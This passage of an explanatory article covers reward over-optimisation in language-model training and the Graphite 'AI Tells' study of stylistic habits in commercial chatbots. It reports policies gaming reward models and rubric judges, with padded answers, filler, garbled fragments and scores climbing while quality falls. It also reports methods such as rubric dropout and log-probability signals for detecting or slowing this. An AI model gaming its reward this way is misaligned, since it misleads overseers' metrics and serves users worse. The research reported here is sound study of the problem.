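Another option is to retrain the reward model on examples of the faults. Bharadwaj and colleagues repaired reward models this way but never trained a policy against them. Baldo and colleagues did both for counselling. They paired replies to the same prompt from their training rollouts. The preferred reply broke no rules and scored in the top quarter under the old reward model, while the rejected reply broke at least one rule. They added about 15,000 of these pairs to the original 30,000 or so training samples.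 The new reward model was about as accurate on the test set (78.6%) as the old one (78.5%).

The policy exploited the new model too. MindEval scores rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. The proposer found 15 faults in this run, most of them different from the original 20, according to the researchers.

The two lists overlap more than that suggests. Both include rules against asking several questions at once, restating the patient's words and offering a menu of answers, and at least six of the 15 new rules have a close counterpart among the old ones. Others address new problems, such as curt replies like "Night." and asking how an exercise felt before the patient has tried it. So the policy found some new exploits, but the retraining failed to remove some old ones. The choice of training pairs may be part of the reason. Every preferred reply had to score well with the old reward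 model, so the new one probably learned many of the old one's preferences along with the corrections.

More rounds of retraining the reward model might do better. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated repeated rounds with a gold reward model and found that over-optimisation shrank as the retrained reward models came closer to the gold one. The improvement levelled off after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained.

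### How far the penalties can be trusted

One language model, GLM 5.2, proposed the penalties, played the simulated patients and judged both benchmarks. The penalties may therefore have taught the policy to avoid what GLM 5.2 marks down, which would raise the benchmark scores even if other readers saw no improvement. Baldo and colleagues had two other models rate the counselling conversations too. Late in training, the penalised run led by 0.45 points with GLM 5.2 as judge, 0.46 with Kimi K3 and 0.64 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so that lead does not depend on one judge. Baldo and colleagues did not run this check on the stories, and the comparisons included no human readers.

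Each run also covered a single task with similar prompts. A general assistant handles many kinds of request, so a habit that appears only in its answers to some of them would be harder to spot in a sample of 32 rollouts.

Even within one task, the method acts only after a habit has appeared. It requires a sample to contain the habit for at least two of the 16 prompts. If a habit occurs in 1% of responses, independently of the prompt, the chance of this is about 4%. The chance rises to 47% if the habit occurs in 5% of responses, and to over 99% at 20%. The proposer must also recognise the habit as a fault. So the model will often have learned a habit quite well before the penalty is applied, though probably not so well that the penalty has no effect.

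The proposer must also write rules that a judge can apply to a single reply, so a rule can discourage opening with "Okay" altogether but can't target the rate at which humans do it.

### Whether rubrics hold up better

A rubric splits the judgement into criteria that a developer can read and correct, so it may be harder to exploit than the score from a learned reward model. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tested this by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that a judge model marked as met. The researchers trained once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models from different developers then graded the same responses against the same rubrics.

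Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated the share that all three frontier models rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The most common error, at about a third of cases, was crediting a response that met only one part of a two-part requirement.

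HealthBench, a separate medical test, confirmed the difference. The model trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

A strong judge still can't penalise a fault that the rubric doesn't mention. The three frontier models compared the medical model trained with the strong judge to its starting model. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they didn't. The table gives their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

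| Quality | Starting model | After rubric training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Average length grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The top mark for conciseness required that "every sentence earns its place", which is close to a definition of text without filler, so the conciseness marks are fairly direct evidence that rubric training added filler. The overall rating is less neutral because judges were instructed to rank a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer, which favours the starting model.

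Some rubrics even require padding. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) prints the 16 criteria for a question about the typical age of children with nursemaid's elbow, a common injury. "Between 1 and 4 years" would answer it. One criterion requires the answer to use two synonyms for the injury at least twice each. Others require a section titled "Upper Age Limit" and a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, even though two criteria require a brief, focused answer.

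*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar result for another medical model, which wrote four times as much after rubric training but did worse on physicians' criteria that weren't used in training. Its answer to "My baby has a fever" ran to more than 10,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' two criteria for that question. Medicine may be an unusually bad case, though. In dialogue and writing, both of the study's judges preferred the trained model, and in science they disagreed.

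Models trained on rubrics can also garble small parts of a story. In one example from *Rubric Curriculum RL*, a reporter has covered small-town oddities for "\_\_+#", where the name of a newspaper should be. Training on the LitBench reward model produced the same kind of fault. The second rule that the proposer added for stories was against garbled fragments.

### Changing the rubric at every step

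If a fixed rubric lists "well-organized" as a criterion for most prompts, a policy can earn credit on all of those prompts by opening every answer with a bulleted summary, whatever the content. Yang and colleagues therefore remove a random 30% or 50% of the criteria from the reward at each training step. They score all rollouts for a prompt on the same remaining criteria so that the comparison is fair, and they use the full rubric for the final evaluation.

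Randomly dropping criteria at each step shrinks every response's advantage by the same proportion on average, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. But the reward becomes less steady for a response that leads on one criterion than for one that leads on several. Suppose one response leads its group by four points on a single criterion, and another leads by one point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of staying, both lead by two points on average, but the first loses its whole lead in half of the steps and the second in only one step in 16. This unsteadiness should slow the learning of tricks that satisfy one criterion, though the researchers offer this only as an intuition.

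They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the models on separate medical and science benchmarks. The table gives these scores as percentages, and "late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Field and model size | Best, no dropout | Late, no dropout | Late, 30% dropped | Late, 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8B | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
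| Medicine, 4B | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine, 1.7B | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8B | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4B | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7B | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Without dropout, the scores followed the familiar rise and fall. In medicine, the 8B model's score peaked around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same responses climbed to 72%. Responses late in training consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every late science response ran to the length limit. A judge that was too harsh by a constant amount would not produce the decline, but a judge whose errors changed with the writing could.

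Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. The 8B science model still lost 16.4 points from its peak with half of the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 without dropout. The medical gains are uncertain because nearly every figure comes from a single run. The researchers repeated one setting, the 4B medical model with 50% dropout, and the second run scored 23.1, about the same as the model trained without dropout. The science gains are larger, but none of the science runs were repeated.

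Random dropout works less well when several criteria repeat one requirement, as in the rubric for nursemaid's elbow. If three criteria state the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only one time in eight. Dropping similar criteria as a block removes the requirement half of the time. Block dropout raised late scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points over ordinary dropout at the same rate. The largest gain came in the repeated medical setting, where ordinary dropout had scored 1.1 points higher in the earlier pair of runs.

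Dropping 60% of the criteria left too little of the rubric and gave slightly worse results than no dropout. Giving more weight to the criteria on which rollouts differed most did worse still, perhaps because these were the criteria the policy was learning to exploit. Dropout does not fix a badly written rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training, and a developer could combine the two methods.

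### Knowing when to stop

In every row of the table, the best score without dropout was higher than the late scores with dropout. A developer who could recognise the peak would have done better to stop there than to keep training with dropout. Regular checks with a stronger judge help to find the peak, whereas the training reward is no guide because it keeps rising afterwards. However, the stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, cost about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini in these experiments.

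*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* proposes a signal that needs no outside judge. The policy first writes responses with the rubric in its instructions. The researchers then compute the per-token log-probability that the policy assigns to these responses with and without the rubric. If the two values are close, the policy already tends to write without the rubric what it would write with it. The comparison makes sense because models follow a rubric well when it is in their instructions. Even before training, the medical model scored 0.75 with the rubric, while the weak-judge run never scored above 0.38 without it.

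During training with the weak judge, the difference between the two log-probabilities stopped shrinking partway through, within 100 steps of the point where the three frontier models' scores peaked. The training judge's score peaked at or near the final checkpoint. Measuring this difference in log-probabilities requires showing the policy a written rubric, so the method doesn't apply directly to a reward model fitted to preferences.

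Researchers can test warning signals like this more strictly if they know in advance which flaw the policy will exploit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment for such tests. They plant a known bias in the judge, train a policy against that judge, and identify when the exploitation begins. They also use the environment to study an automated agent that searches the training logs for that moment.

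## Whether suppressed patterns return in other forms

Kannike's second student nearly stopped writing corrective contrasts and began joining sentences with ", which". After Baldo and colleagues retrained their reward model, the policy exploited it in new ways. Cases like these support a popular claim that removing one habit from a model only produces another.

People make this claim in a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, an equal amount of something else replaces every habit that training removes, so a measure covering all patterns would stay level from one model to the next, however many habits the developer suppresses. In the weak form, some substitutes appear, so the same measure would fall by less than the amount removed. In both forms, suppression causes the new habits, so a copy of the model trained without it should lack them.

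### When each form would hold

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives conditions under which a suppressed pattern does or does not return in another form. Suppose the starting model writes "not X but Y" in 3% of responses and "more than X, it is Y" in another 2%, and the reward model adds 0.3 for either. The developer then bans the first construction completely and changes nothing else.

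| β | "Not X but Y" before the ban | "More than X" before | Either one before | "More than X" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 31% | 21% | 51% | 30% |
| 0.05 | 57% | 38% | 95.5% | 89.5% |

The ban leaves the relative odds of all other responses unchanged, so "more than X" becomes more common even though its reward hasn't changed. With β at 0.1, the share of responses containing a contrast falls from 51% to 30%, as the weak form predicts. With β at 0.05, it falls only from 95.5% to 89.5%, which a reader would hardly notice. If the developer removed the 0.3 bonus instead, the two constructions together would return to 5% at either value of β.

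The strong form is therefore nearly true when a developer penalises one expression of a quality that the reward still strongly favours. It should fail when the lost probability spreads over many alternatives. For example, a model that stops naming every princess Elara and picks among a hundred other names has no new overused name. In Paech and colleagues' experiments, training against 2,000 patterns with FTPO barely changed lexical variety, so the replacements were probably spread widely, though a general measure of variety could miss a few new overused phrases.

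### The Graphite study

The most extensive comparison of recent commercial models is *AI Tells* (Druck et al., 2026), from the digital marketing agency Graphite. Nine models each wrote articles on the same topics as 10,000 human articles that predate ChatGPT. According to Punto Informatico's *Come riconoscere un testo scritto dall'AI, lo studio di Graphite*, the models received only summaries, so that they could not copy the original wording. *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026) adds that every model got one fixed prompt, which did not ask it to imitate people or avoid known habits. The study therefore measures how models write by default.

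The researchers call a pattern a tell if it passes a minimum frequency and occurs at least twice as often in a model's articles as in the human ones, after adjusting for the amount of text. The pattern can be a word, a phrase of two or three words, or a frame with gaps, such as "why _ matters".

Across the nine models, the study found nearly 13,000 tells, 65% of them in only one model family. Claude Opus 5 favoured superlatives such as "single most", and Gemini 3.1 Pro favoured formal transitions such as "furthermore". Compared with the human writers, GPT-6 Astra used em dashes 88% less often and a set of well-known signs of machine writing 29% less often, but it used corrective phrases such as "rather than" and "not just" about 12 times as often.

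The 1 October update to Graphite's *AI Tells* (2026) added Claude Opus 5.5 and compared ten models on 9,974 topics. The table combines those results with the underlying scores that Franzen reports.

| Measure | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Em dashes per 1,000 words | 2.92 | 0.015 | −99% |
| Mannered prose (0 to 100) | 16.75 | 10.57 | −37% |
| Divergence from human word use | 0.064 | 0.052 | −19% |
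| Number of tells | 2,666 | 2,548 | −4% |

"Mannered prose" is Anthropic's term for metaphor and flourish in place of direct statement. Clubic's *Les textes de Claude Opus 5.5 sont plus humains* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored articles on 1,000 of the topics for mannered prose, without knowing which model had written each one. The human articles averaged 6.65 and Astra's averaged 7.91.

Clubic also relays advice from the technology site Gizmodo to treat the results with caution because they come from a marketing agency. Gizmodo's writer compared the developers' efforts to a game of whack-a-mole. Graphite has published the articles and the lists of tells for download, so other researchers can check the counts.

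The Economist found a similar turnover when it had chatbots write versions of its own articles, a comparison covering 1.2 million words. Its report, which the Hindustan Times republished as *How to spot AI writing*, says that chatbots now overuse different words and no longer "delve". Gruber (2026) quotes its finding that only Claude still used em dashes more often than people did.

### Whether the total falls

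Franzen counted 3,746 tells for Claude Opus 4, 3,059 for Opus 4.6, 2,666 for Opus 5 and 2,548 for Opus 5.5, a drop of 32%. If the strong form were true, the other measures should have risen as em dashes and mannered prose declined between the last two versions, but they fell as well.

OpenAI's models fit the strong form better. Astra had about 3,700 tells, slightly more than GPT-5.6 Sol, and its divergence from human word use was 8% higher (0.109 against 0.101). Only 45% of the tells found in either model occurred in both. If each model had exactly 3,700 tells, they would share about 2,300, and about 1,400 new tells would have replaced the same number of old ones.

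Suppressing a few famous habits could not plausibly explain that much turnover. If a developer trained against a few dozen phrases, each would need dozens of substitutes to account for 1,400 new tells. Some of the turnover also comes from the threshold, since a phrase that rises only slightly, from 1.9 to 2.1 times the human rate, counts as a new tell.

Em dashes are a poor test of either form, at least in articles. Druck and colleagues found that Opus 5 used them about as often as the human writers did, so they were not a tell for that model. Removing nearly all of them could not lower the count of tells, and it moved the model's em dash rate away from the human rate.

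The best candidate for a direct substitute is "is more than a _ it", a frame that Opus 5.5 uses 98 times as often as people do. Punto Informatico describes it as a loophole that replaced the banned "it's not X, it's Y". The two are clearly similar, but the factor of 98 only compares the model with people. It doesn't show whether the frame became more common as the older one declined, which replacement would require. Claude was also already using similar frames, such as "less like a _ and more like", which Opus 5 used about 105 times as often as human writers.

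### What a count of tells can hide

Counting the patterns that exceed a threshold treats one at twice the human rate the same as one at a hundred times that rate. Here are five invented patterns in two versions of a model. Each number is a multiple of the human rate.

| Pattern | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 6 |
| B | 12 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 3 |
| D | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| E | 1.5 | 2.3 |

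The number of tells rises from four to five, but the average multiple falls from 12.2 to 3.5, so most readers would find the new version much less repetitive. Something like this may have happened with Claude. Graphite tracks 11 familiar features separately, and Franzen reports that their combined power to distinguish Claude's text from human text fell by 53% between Opus 4 and Opus 5.5, while the number of tells fell by 32%. But those features are the ones developers are most likely to have worked on, so they may not represent the rest.

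The measure of divergence does take the size of an excess into account. Clubic identifies it as the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If P is the distribution of words in human articles, Q the distribution in the model's, and M the average of the two, it equals

½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M).

A word that the model uses as often as people do adds nothing to the divergence. A word used at ten times the human rate adds about eight times as much as the same word at three times the rate, although either counts as one tell. This is how the divergence could fall by 19% while the number of tells fell by only 4%. But the divergence can miss overused phrases, because it covers only single words and common words dominate it. Opus 5.5 writes "this matters" 116 times as often as people do, but the phrase barely affects the score because both words are ordinary.

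One habit can also produce several tells, so the number of tells doesn't equal the number of habits. "This matters", "why _ matters" and "matters most" are three tells for Opus 5.5, but they probably all come from a single tendency to announce importance. If training removed that tendency, the count would drop by at least three. If training split one phrase into several variants, the count would rise.

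Training also shouldn't aim to reduce a model's count of tells to zero. The human articles presumably come from many authors, whose preferences average out, while each set of machine articles comes from one model. A single journalist who wrote 10,000 articles would also use many phrases at twice the average rate. Counting the tells of a few prolific human writers by the same method would show how much of a model's total reflects the normal differences between individual writers.

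A better test of the strong form would add up the excess uses per 1,000 words over the human rate, counting overlapping phrases only once. Graphite's downloadable articles should make this possible.

None of these measures shows which model writes better. Of the three models, Astra is closest to the human articles in mannered prose but furthest from them in word use. Druck told Franzen that the study doesn't evaluate quality.

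### Punctuation as a test

Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, also found a drop in Claude's use of em dashes, this time in chat. In its sample of responses from August and September 2026, as reported in Playtech's *Claude Opus 5.5 renunță aproape complet la unul dintre cele mai evidente*, the rate fell from 15.2 per 1,000 words in Opus 5 to 0.8 in Opus 5.5. Opus 5's rate in chat was about five times what Graphite found in articles.

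Punctuation suits a test of substitution because something has to join or separate the clauses that a dash used to connect. Semicolons, an obvious alternative, also fell, from 6.10 to 1.64 per 1,000 words. The average sentence shrank from 12.14 words to 10.03, which means about 17 more sentences per 1,000 words, close to the roughly 19 dashes and semicolons that disappeared. The simplest explanation is that Opus 5.5 ends a sentence where Opus 5 would have continued it, although these averages can't confirm this for individual sentences.

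In this case the old pattern returned in another form, the full stop, which is hardly a tic. The change could still go too far, though, because short sentences can become monotonous, as they did in Kannike's released model.

In Arena's sample, the average response also grew from 453 words to 481, and Menow's *Claude Opus 5.5 écrit moins “comme une IA”* reports a sharp rise in words such as "perhaps" and "probably". These counts alone don't show whether the extra words are useful detail or filler, or whether the hedges are accurate.

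### Why the cause remains unknown

New models differ from old ones in more than their training on style. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes a new model family that performs better, costs 40% less to run and scores higher on tests of safe behaviour. Each of those changes may have involved new data or rewards, and any of them could alter the model's vocabulary. Opus 5.5 uses "can help you" eight times as often as Opus 5. The phrase could be replacing a suppressed one, but the increase could equally come from training the model to be more helpful.

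Training for honesty might also explain Astra's habits. Clubic reports that Astra uses "does not establish" 275 times as often as Opus 5.5, and Franzen gives a factor of 17 for "not necessarily". OpenAI describes Astra as its most aligned model so far and praises its transparent communication. Training for honesty might well encourage phrases that limit a claim, just as Zamaraeva and colleagues found more disavowals after models revised papers in response to criticism. If so, Astra would have acquired these phrases even without training against em dashes.

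Druck suspects that developers test for certain well-known patterns and try to remove them, but Franzen notes that the analysis doesn't establish which training decisions caused the changes. Outside analysts have only the finished models, so a developer would have to test this by training two copies of a model from the same checkpoint, penalising a habit in only one, and comparing every pattern in their writing.

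### What developers say about style

Anthropic says communication was a concern for users of Opus 5, according to Oberoi (2026) in *Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5.5 packs more brains for fewer bucks*. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports Anthropic's claims that Opus 5.5 is easier to understand, puts key information earlier and follows writing instructions more closely. These claims don't identify the reward or the data behind the improvements. Only following writing instructions more closely would help a user who wants to get rid of a particular phrase.

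OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, warns that Astra tends towards detailed, formatted responses and may repeat phrases across sessions. It includes an instruction that developers can paste into their prompts to tell the model to avoid "slop words or phrases" such as "delve", "leverage", "it's worth noting" and "genuinely", as well as closing summaries that begin "In short" and invented labels such as "exact-head checks".

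The rule on corrective contrasts forbids "X, not Y" only when the phrase introduces an alternative that the user didn't ask about. Peng and colleagues asked their annotators a similar question: whether the context gives a reason to mention X. A model that has the whole conversation in its prompt can at least try to apply such a rule, unlike a program that counts phrases.

The guide implies that OpenAI's training had not reliably removed these habits by the time the company released the model. This doesn't show that training couldn't have removed them, because the company may have given other goals priority or preferred to leave style to the businesses that use its models. With instructions, a bank and a games company can choose different styles, while a penalty in training affects both. OpenAI also says that Astra follows instructions better than its earlier models, which should make instructions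 a more effective remedy.

But an instruction only works when someone includes it. Graphite's prompt gave no advice on style, and in those articles Astra used corrective phrases 12 times as often as human writers did. Many people who use a model to write an article probably give no style advice either. The list also seems partly out of date, since it includes "delve" and Astra already uses well-known tells less often than people do.

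Some habits that developers first handled with instructions have since become rare without them. In *The Optionality Trap*, Lamba recalls that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it a "small-but-happy win" when he announced that ChatGPT would obey users who told it to avoid em dashes. Graphite found in its update that Astra uses them 95% less often than GPT-5 did, without any such instruction.

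*Using GPT-6.2*, OpenAI's guide for a later model, suggests further progress but also a new fault. It describes GPT-6.2 Astra as more concise and direct by default, and advises developers to reconsider old instructions such as "be concise". The guide no longer lists forbidden phrases. Instead, it warns that during long tasks the model can carry shorthand from its own reasoning, or from other agents, into its final answer. It suggests telling the model to write the answer afresh for someone who has not followed the work. A model trained to write less might well start leaving out what its reader needs, but OpenAI does not say whether the shorthand came from the same training as the brevity.
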